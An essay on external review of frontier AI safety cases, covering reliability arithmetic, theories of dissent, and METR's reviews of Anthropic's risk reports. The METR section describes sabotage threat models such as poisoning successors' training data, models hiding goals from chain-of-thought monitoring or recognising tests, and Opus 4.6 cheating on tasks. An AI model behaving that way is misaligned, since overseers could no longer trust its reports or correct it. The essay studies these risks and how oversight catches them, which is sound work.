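# Mandated external review of frontier AI developers' safety cases and its effect on reliability

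## Safety cases and how a review can make them more reliable

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from evidence, that people can use a system for a particular purpose with an acceptable level of risk. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades, and developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have started to write them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, and a reviewer examines it before it goes to the decision-makers. The reviewer may be a colleague of the author. In an external review, the reviewer does not work for the developer, and in an adversarial review, the reviewer tries to show that the case fails.

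The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after a series of accidents made people doubt the older approach, in which a company only had to show that its product followed a list of design rules. A safety case puts more of the burden on the developer, because everyone must assume the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

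Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has also introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. OpenAI lists only its own bodies as reviewing or overseeing these decisions: an advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. Whether outsiders should also review safety cases, and whether the law should require developers to let them, depends largely on whether outside review leaves fewer bad arguments in those cases.

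### Claim, argument and evidence

The simplest kind of AI safety case is an "inability" argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries. A very short one about biological weapons might read as follows:

- Claim: the model cannot give a person without laboratory training enough help to make a biological weapon.
- Argument: practical laboratory problems are what stops such a person, so a model that cannot solve them does not bring the weapon within reach.
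- Evidence: on a test about laboratory procedures, the model scored below the threshold that outside experts had set.

The scores here could be accurate and the case still wrong, for instance if something other than a lack of laboratory skill stops an untrained person. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for stricter safety arguments, distinguishes undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim. For example, the questions may have measured textbook microbiology, or the developer may have run the test on an earlier version of the model. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of the model guiding a novice through a procedure it had failed in the test.

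*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies rules under which an open defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the claim that the system is safe. The case is unfinished until its author refutes the defeater or openly accepts it as a remaining doubt, so a single good question about the test is enough to suspend the conclusion.

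### Why authors miss their own flaws

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read information in a way that supports what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a natural concern here, because the author's whole task is to build a case in the system's favour. They also recommend a way of weighing evidence that shows where the bias does its damage. It comes from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, and it runs from −1 to 1:

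weight = [P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)]

Here e is the evidence, c is the claim and ¬c is its negation. An author tends to ask only how well the evidence fits the claim, which is P(e|c). In an invented example, a model without laboratory skill scores low on the test 95% of the time, but a model with the skill also scores low 60% of the time because the testers prompted it badly. A low score looks like strong support for the claim if the author considers only P(e|c), but its weight is only about 0.23.

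According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, considers confirmation bias one of their main problems. Defenders of safety cases mostly agree. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss several other objections as resting on false premises but treat this one as credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reported that researchers had found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. AI developers may be especially prone to it. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers tend to build a model first and then argue that it is safe because they looked for problems and could not find any. Developers who expected to find no problems are badly placed to judge how thoroughly they searched.

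These problems can arise without bad faith, but commercial pressure makes them worse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers decide whether their own systems are too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market position, and that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. A fresh reader can correct an honest oversight, but commercial pressure is harder to address because it also gives the developer a reason not to fix a flaw that a reviewer has pointed out.

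### Reviewing, testing and auditing

"External assessment" can mean several different jobs, only one of which is reviewing the developer's own argument to check whether the safety case's conclusion follows. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this a holistic review. The common errors it lists include treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, dismissing contrary findings, and underestimating attackers' abilities. It also concedes that a reviewer who only reads documents may not learn how the safeguards behave in practice, because the documents show how the developer intended them to work.

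In independent testing, outsiders run experiments of their own design. In the biological example, they would write new laboratory problems or try to trick the model into helping. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under recent agreements, Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations, which is closer to reviewing the argument. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release and that developers then addressed them. Outside findings can therefore lead to repairs, but a list of successes doesn't show how many faults the testers missed. A clean result from an outside test also doesn't correct a bad inference in the developer's case.

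An audit, in the narrow sense, checks whether a company follows a stated rule or its own policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the policy is good enough to contain the risk. An auditor of the biological case would check that the developer ran the promised tests on schedule and that the right people approved the results, so the developer could pass even if a test measured the wrong thing.

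The meaning of "auditing" is not settled. Brundage and colleagues use the term much more broadly, to include verifying the developer's safety claims with access to confidential information. So a law or contract that demands an "audit" may or may not require anyone to examine the safety argument.

### Reliability as a probability

The reliability of a safety case is the probability that its argument is sound, given that the people who decide have accepted it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters so much for catastrophic risks. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The chance that anyone should care about is

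P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The first product is the risk when the argument holds, multiplied by the probability that it holds. The second does the same for an argument that fails.

Flawed safety cases can account for most of the total risk, as an example with invented figures shows. A developer claims in its safety case that the risk is 1 in a million. Of such cases, 10% are flawed, and the risk in those is 1 in 1,000. The sound cases contribute 0.9 × 0.000001, or 0.0000009, to the total, and the flawed ones contribute 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. The total is about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times the claimed risk, and 99% of it comes from the flawed cases. Reducing the risk in the sound cases to 1 in a billion would lower the total by less than 1%.

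Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the risk estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. The correction is smaller when a developer admits to a substantial risk.

A figure of 10% for how often such arguments are flawed in frontier AI is only a guess, and Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work even in older industries. Ord and colleagues used retractions in scientific publishing to estimate a rough lower bound. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get. The share of flawed papers could be higher, since a paper can be wrong without being retracted.

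Their best example is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in the United States. The report, written before the collider started up, drew on an analysis that put the risk of destroying the planet through an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than the risk estimate itself. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument relied on the fact that Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions so far, but nobody would be around to observe the alternative. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion. The experts had missed a real flaw, but the collider was still, as far as anyone can tell, safe. The formula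 needs a separate term for the risk when the argument fails because a broken argument does not show that the system is dangerous.

One remedy that Ord and colleagues propose amounts to adversarial review. A "red" team of devil's advocates is set against the team that makes the assessment, and the two criticize each other's work over repeated rounds.

### What a review changes

Let f be the share of safety cases that are flawed before review. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a review finds a serious flaw that is there. The response rate, r, is the probability that the developer then repairs the flaw or changes its decision. The flawed share left after review is

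f(1 − d × r)

With f at 10% and d at 50%, and the other figures as in the example above, the results are these.

| Findings the developer acts on | Flawed cases left | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | about 1 in 19,600 |
| Half | 7.5% | about 1 in 13,200 |
| None | 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |

Because d and r multiply, even an excellent reviewer removes no flaws if the developer ignores the findings. When both rates are 50%, raising either one to 100% removes the same number of additional flaws.

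The 50% detection rate is an assumption, though researchers have measured detection in controlled trials of reviewers and auditors. Reviewers have biases of their own, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for defeaters can become superficial. A second reviewer would raise the detection rate to 75% if each reviewer independently found half the flaws. If both share the developer's assumptions, they will tend to miss the same flaws and the gain will be smaller.

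The response rate is harder to measure because it counts only genuine flaws. Reviewers are sometimes mistaken, so a developer may be right to reject a finding. An outsider cannot tell a justified refusal from a convenient one unless the developer gives its reasons, which is why *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends a written rationale whenever someone dismisses a defeater. Timing probably matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent external reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias but observe that they mostly arrive towards the end, when a repair is more likely to delay the launch.

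The formula also applies only if a repair works and adds no new flaw. If the developer withdraws the system instead, fewer accepted cases remain, and the 5% in the first row becomes 5.3%.

It leaves out two larger effects. First, developers may write better cases because they expect a review, which would lower f before the review begins. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they anticipated an audit, but this is only indirect evidence about how developers write AI safety cases. If expecting a review lowered f from 10% to 8%, the total risk in the example would fall by about a fifth, even if the developer ignored every finding.

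The other effect works in the opposite direction, because a passed review can create unwarranted confidence. Homewood and colleagues warn of a false sense of security when a reviewer wrongly approves a company, and add that reviewers who want to keep a large client have a reason to be lenient. A developer that trusts such a result may release the model more widely or monitor it less closely, which raises the risk when the safety argument is unsound. If review halved the share of flawed cases to 5% but the added confidence doubled the risk in a flawed case to 1 in 500, the total risk would return to about 1 in 9,900.

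## What theories of dissent require of criticism

Outside review removes flaws from a safety case only if the developer responds to what the reviewers find. Philosophers of science and politics have long disagreed about what people owe their critics. Some think a reasoned refusal is enough, while others want a third party to judge the dispute. They also disagree about whether every critic deserves a reply.

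### Mill on hearing the other side

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), opposes silencing any opinion, even one that nearly everybody rejects. If the opinion is true, silencing it keeps people in error, and whoever silences it assumes they cannot be wrong. More often, Mill thinks, the opinion is partly true and supplies something the accepted view lacks. Even a wholly false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means.

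Mill argues that whether an opinion is harmful is also a matter of opinion. An official who suppresses an opinion as too harmful to allow, whether or not it is true, therefore still claims to be infallible, but about its harm rather than its truth.

He thinks people may act confidently on their beliefs if they have left them open to challenge, and he remarks that even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if nobody could question it. The formula for weighing evidence in the previous section shows why. A belief that nobody may challenge survives whether it is true or false, so its survival has a weight of zero. Survival counts as evidence only when critics have had a fair chance to refute the belief.

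Mill also cares who makes the objection. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he writes. He thinks students should hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and will defend them as hard as they can, not just from their own teachers, who add the refutations. A person who reports an argument without believing it is likely to leave out what makes it persuasive.

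However, when an important truth has no living opponents, he says people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He notes that even the Catholic Church, which he considers the most intolerant of churches, listened to a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint. On this view, an assigned critic is better than none but worse than a sincere one. Psychologists have since tested this ranking in experiments.

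For anyone designing a review, the weak point in Mill's account is that it gives critics no way to make others consider their objections. Mill admires people who seek out objections and work out what is wrong with the bad ones, but a government could let its critics publish whatever they liked and never read it.

### Longino's four norms

Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, places that duty on whole communities. Her *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) starts from the premise that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and people who all share an assumption seldom notice it. In one of her examples, researchers who believed that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted chipped stones from early human sites as hunting tools. Others, who gave women's gathering the central role, saw tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones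 alone could not show which interpretation was right, but each group was well placed to notice what the other had taken for granted.

Longino concludes that objectivity belongs mainly to communities and comes in degrees, depending on how well a community exposes its assumptions to criticism. She set out four norms for doing this in 1990 and revised them for *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001). Rolin (2021) lists them as publicly recognized venues, uptake of criticism, shared standards and tempered equality of intellectual authority. They work as follows:

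- Venues are recognized places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Criticism should carry nearly as much weight there as original research.
- Uptake means that the community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs have to change over time in response to the discussion.
- Shared standards are public criteria for judging theories and methods. Critics must appeal to some of them if their objections are to be relevant, though the standards are open to criticism too.
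- Tempered equality means that political or economic power must not decide whose arguments count. Soviet genetics under Trofim Lysenko, whose theories won through state backing, violated this norm. The equality is "tempered" because differences in expertise may still matter.

Uptake, the norm that readers most easily misunderstand, requires an answer and a willingness to change, but not agreement. Longino does not expect scientists to recant whenever someone criticizes their work, and she thinks a good defence can improve everyone's understanding. But scientists may not carry on as if nobody had objected, and critics who receive a good answer must address it instead of repeating the objection.

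A community can therefore reject a criticism with reasons and still satisfy the norm of uptake, but one such refusal is little evidence that it does. Longino looks for evidence in how a community behaves over years, including the content of its textbooks and which projects win grants. A community that answered every objection courteously for decades but never revised anything would fail the norm.

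### Anderson on objecting after the decision

Mill and Longino write mostly about beliefs, while Elizabeth Anderson's "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006) is about collective decisions. Anderson thinks criticism remains useful after a vote.

She contrasts her view with one based on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has a right answer, each voter has a better than even chance of finding it, and the voters err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its advantage grows with the number of voters. If 1,001 people vote and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. Anyone who accepts these assumptions and ends up in the minority has an excellent reason to think they were wrong. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* finds the same weakness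 in theories of democracy that give great weight to correct outcomes, because they tend to treat persistent dissent as error.

Anderson instead follows the American philosopher John Dewey and treats a policy as an experiment. Before the decision, people with different experience can predict different effects. Afterwards, the people who live with the policy are often the first to know its real effects. Petitions, protests, a free press and elections carry that knowledge back to those in charge. For the same reason, Anderson is wary of making consensus the goal. Pressure to agree can hide doubts that decision-makers will later need to know about, whereas a majority vote leaves the disagreement in the open.

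Her case study is community forestry in South Asia, where villagers manage local forests together but women have often had little say. Women gather much of the firewood and fodder, so they know a great deal about the state of the forest and which restrictions a household can live with. Committees of men made rules without that knowledge, and some of the rules were so impractical that women had to break them. The women's objections would have improved the rules at any stage, even long after the committees adopted them.

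This approach works best when people can reverse a decision before it does much damage. A forestry committee, for example, can reopen a closed forest after a bad season. But if the first sign of a mistake is a burst dam, the feedback comes too late for the people living below it, so critics have to object before anyone fills the reservoir.

### Pettit on who judges the challenge

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, approaches dissent through the idea of freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination, which is the power to interfere in someone's life at will. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could choose to interfere at any time.

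Governments interfere with everyone through taxes and laws. Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating people if something forces them to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. Universal consent would be impossible, so he relies on contestability, citizens' standing ability to challenge decisions effectively. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) explains that Pettit allows outvoted citizens to go on opposing the majority's decision, whereas Rousseau, as Pettit reads him, thinks they should accept and comply with it.

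Contestability has three conditions. Challengers need a basis, so decision-makers must act on reasons that others can examine rather than on the outcome of a bargain. Anybody can dispute a reason, including people who have nothing to trade in a bargain. Challengers also need a channel, such as a representative, an ombudsman or a court, and it must be open to groups that are easy to overlook. Finally, they need a forum that gives the challenge a proper hearing. Pettit would send some disputes to tribunals or other bodies at a distance from day-to-day politics, because popular feeling can drown out a good case in open political debate. People who lose there should still be able to see that the hearing was impartial.

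An invented case shows how much his view differs from Longino's. A water authority plans to raise the level of a reservoir, and an engineer objects that the authority left a weak layer of rock under the dam out of its calculations. The authority replies within a month, explains why the layer does not matter and goes ahead with the plan.

If the reply meets the objection by the ordinary standards of engineering, and the authority has changed its plans in response to other criticism, the authority has satisfied Longino's norm of uptake. Pettit would object that the authority judged its own case, so the people downstream had to rely on its good faith, much as a slave relies on a master's kindness. He would want them to be able to take the dispute to a body with the power to stop the plan. Anderson would want instruments in the dam and a standing arrangement for lowering the water again if the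 readings looked bad.

The two philosophers disagree partly because they have different institutions in mind. No single scientist controls what other scientists believe. If one laboratory dismisses an objection, the critic can publish it, and other researchers can decide for themselves. Longino can accept a reasoned refusal because so many others are free to disagree with it. The water authority has no such rivals, so its refusal settles the matter for everyone in the valley. Longino's norm is therefore much weaker when applied to one organization with the final word than when applied to a scientific field.

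Under Pettit's solution, an outside tribunal may understand dams less well than the authority does, and opponents can use appeals to delay a correct decision. His argument is mainly about freedom from other people's unchecked power, so it does not prove that an independent judge will make fewer mistakes.

### Criticism that does harm

A duty to answer everybody could be burdensome. Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* that some dissent impedes knowledge. Such dissent can force scientists to spend their time on a stream of unhelpful objections and make them afraid to study a topic or defend their results firmly.

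Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick", a graph by the climate scientist Michael Mann and two colleagues that showed a steep rise in temperatures in the twentieth century. Two critics from outside climate science claimed first that the data were bad and later that the curve came from a statistical choice. According to Biddle and Leuschner, the critics had used an incorrect version of the data, and their second analysis discarded a real warming pattern as noise. Climate scientists quickly rejected both papers. An American congressman nevertheless wrote to Mann and his colleagues, citing press coverage of the dispute, and demanded that Mann hand over his computer code, lists of his funders and a detailed account of his work. Mann had to find a lawyer and lost time for research and teaching.

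It would be simple to exclude critics who have a political or financial motive, but Biddle and Leuschner reject that test. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and a wish for money or fame can lead them to useful discoveries. Their motives are also hard to prove. They propose instead that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when all of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
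2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of the public.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, shows how a study can meet the second and third conditions. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, but no industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although toxicologists are supposed to choose animals that respond to the type of substance being tested.

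Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann are the best-known opponents of such criteria. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, they call it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to public policy, and in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) they add that the usual remedies could make matters worse. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, sets out their objections to Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or spread doubt about childhood vaccines, work against the financial interests of drug companies, so the conditions miss two obvious examples of harmful dissent. As Miller notes, this does not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who offered sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, but it makes their list less useful.

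The objection about standards is more serious. The two sides are often disagreeing about whether someone has violated a standard at all, since one side may treat as evidence what the other dismisses as noise. Longino's uptake requirement has a similar problem, because somebody must decide whether the critics have ignored a good answer and when the community may stop replying to them. If the people under criticism decide this, they can dismiss a sound objection as tiresome.

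Other philosophers defend a selective approach. Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that leaving dissent alone can be misguided and dangerous too. Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, accepts the worry about wrongly disqualifying critics but wants to expose manufactured dissent. Miller tries to repair the criteria, calling dissent inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unjustly, or sets evidence thresholds that make some results practically impossible to reach. His example of a bad threshold is an industry researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybirds and found almost all of them dead after eight days. In a second experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe, a fault that can be seen without knowing the researcher's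 motives.

The dispute gives little support to excluding critics before hearing them. Miller's ladybird test, for instance, requires someone to examine how the study was done. Much of the damage in the hockey stick affair also came through the press and Congress, outside the scientific exchange. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* revises Biddle and Leuschner's account along these lines and traces the harm to skewed research combined with effective public dissemination. A weak objection should therefore do less damage when presented to a competent panel than when spread through a publicity campaign.

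The four conditions also apply unevenly to the two sides of a safety dispute. They describe dissent that protects producers from false alarms while leaving the public exposed to harm. A critic who disputes a manufacturer's claim that its product is safe usually does the reverse, risking a false alarm to protect the public. Such criticism can still be wrong or waste time, but it normally fails the third condition, so the manufacturer cannot use Biddle and Leuschner's argument to justify ignoring it.

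In *Social Empiricism* (2001), the philosopher of science Miriam Solomon argues that a scientific community benefits from dissent when each rival theory has some empirical success that the others lack, and when the influences on scientists spread their support in proportion to those successes. These influences can include personal ambition and local habit. Geologists working in the southern hemisphere, for example, saw matching rocks and fossils on separate continents and were readier than many northern colleagues to believe that the continents had moved. Their bias helped keep a promising theory alive. Solomon does not think dissent is valuable in itself, so when one theory has all the successes, she thinks the community should settle on it. Mill would still want someone to attack that theory, so that its supporters remembered why they believed it.

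Solomon's conditions are easier to apply in hindsight. At the start of a dispute, people may not know whether the dissenters have any evidence that the accepted view cannot explain until they examine the objection. Her account is therefore a reason to stop answering a critic once people have examined the objection and found no such evidence, but it is a poor reason to refuse to examine the objection at all.

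### Six tests

These texts supply six tests for any institution that claims to take criticism seriously. None of the philosophers proposes the whole list.

1. Standing: can the people with relevant knowledge, or with something to lose, raise an objection? Longino's tempered equality and Pettit's open channel both support this test, and so does Anderson's study of the forest committees. Mill would add that some of the critics should believe what they say.
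2. Information: can critics see the reasons and evidence behind the decision? This is Pettit's basis for a challenge. Longino's critics need the same access, because they cannot question an assumption or a method that they cannot see.
3. A forum: is there a recognized place where the objection gets a proper hearing? Longino's venues and Pettit's forum both meet this description, but Pettit also wants the hearing to be impartial, which is difficult if the decision-maker conducts it.
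4. Shared standards: do both sides know what would count as a good objection and a good reply? The test comes from Longino. The argument over harmful dissent strengthens it, since without public standards the recipient can call any unwelcome criticism incompetent. Solomon's demand for empirical success is one such standard.
5. An answer owed: must the recipient respond to the substance of the objection and give reasons for rejecting it? Longino's uptake is the main source. Mill praises people who answer their critics but does not oblige them to, and Solomon's view suggests that the duty should lapse once a critic has nothing new to offer.
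6. A real chance that the decision changes: could a good objection alter the outcome, and has one ever done so? Anderson needs this because feedback is useless to a government that cannot revise its policies. Longino looks for change across a community over time, so she can accept a refusal in a particular case. Pettit's version is the most demanding, because the chance of change must not depend on the goodwill of the body under challenge.

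## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do without human help. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five external reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to the list of posts in METR's *Updates*. The first three are especially useful for judging how outside criticism affects a safety argument, because METR described how its objections changed as Anthropic revised its reports or agreed to revise them.

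All three reviews use nearly the same grading scheme, which METR set out in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An objection about "adequacy of information" means Anthropic explained its evidence poorly or left out something it could easily have supplied. An objection about "analytical rigor" means the reasoning does not support the claim. METR then grades each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a significant issue raises real doubt about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR states separately whether it agrees with each claim, so it can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. None of the three reviews lists a critical issue.

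### October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models that Anthropic had already deployed, as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research or poisoning its successors' training data. It argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

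METR started work on August 20, 2025. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft and a draft review by an internal group that stress-tests such arguments. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication, so the check was weak, though it found no substantial inconsistency.

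The checklist led to a correction. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relies partly on reading this "chain of thought" to catch bad behaviour. If training penalizes a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may stop writing them down and still behave badly. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had been wrong, or at least too confident, about a fact on which its argument depended. A reviewer with only the finished report would probably not have discovered this.

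METR agreed that the risk from both models was low, but three significant objections remained:

- Opus 4 might hide bad goals just by never putting them into words, which takes much less skill than covering its tracks during a complex task.
- The model might recognize a safety test without visibly reasoning about it. Good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.
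- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR thought current systems might conceivably manage either one if a developer took no precautions.

METR could live with these gaps because Opus 4 had limited abilities and because of its experience with earlier models.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it had cut from the report. METR found the cuts justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note that it had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential material before publication and changed nothing.

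### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic shared its next sabotage report with METR on February 11, 2026. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and sent back a draft review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR published reviews of both versions on March 12. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both was a good choice, since a review of the revised text alone would have left out most of the flaws removed during the process.

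In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It mainly doubted the alignment assessment, the tests and monitoring that Anthropic used to look for dangerous goals. METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected that it had missed more. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though it warned that the two measurements were not strictly comparable. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

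Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment. METR marked its agreement with this claim as "uncertain", and it was the only one of the report's four key claims that METR did not accept. METR also complained that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR discussed again in its next review.

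After Anthropic's revision, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had argued as if dangerous goals would arise mainly from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR replied that other stages could plausibly produce them too. In the second, METR asked for clearer, preferably testable, statements about which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

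Anthropic resolved or eased some of METR's other objections privately. METR had wanted to know whether the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded models for seeking power. After Anthropic described an automated scan of the tasks, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Still, the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and Anthropic's staff had given those only a basic check. Readers of the public report cannot tell whether METR was right to be reassured, because the details stayed private.

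In another private answer, Anthropic said that one of its experiments, on carrying out secret side tasks without attracting attention, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. That seems the right response, because an error that the developer happens to mention suggests there may be others in the experiments it has not rechecked.

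### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

The third review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on automated research and development. This is the danger that AI systems do research themselves and bring about dangerous technologies before anyone is ready. METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR explained in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey because most of its tests had become too easy to settle the question.

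The crucial question was whether modest improvements to the software around the model could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven of the 16 participants straight away chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Of the other five, three said a replacement was likely and two said it was already possible, according to figures from Anthropic that METR had quoted in March. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its report then stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

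METR called that sentence inaccurate because one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", so it had in effect counted a missing answer as a no. METR suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

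Even with the sentence corrected, sixteen honest, unanimous answers could not have shown that the chance was very low, because someone who thought it was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. METR also pointed out that Anthropic told staff, in the survey's title and opening line, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a danger level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

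METR also worried that a personal conversation might push people towards the reassuring answer, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Another weakness was that Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. It would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and ticked "unlikely" by mistake, so the follow-up was bound to shift the result towards lower risk. Confirmation bias can enter a safety case in this way, through a check that looks reasonable, without anyone intending it.

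METR's most important objection, which would have applied even if the survey had been perfect, was that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the direction, progress could become fast enough to cause the harms Anthropic was worried about. Showing that the model cannot replace a researcher doesn't rule this out. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before other fields, such as biology.

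METR found the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. METR says that without this outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if the answers had not reassured it. The grades therefore depend partly on evidence outside the report, so a reader who learns that a review found no critical issues could easily think the report's argument was stronger than it was.

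The particle collider described earlier was a similar case, with a faulty argument and a conclusion that was probably true. But Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from months of uneventful public use when it decided to release the model. Such evidence is also more informative about some risks than others. If Opus 4.6 had automated much of biology, somebody outside Anthropic would probably have noticed, but if it had sped up AI research within the company, most of the evidence would have been in Anthropic's own files.

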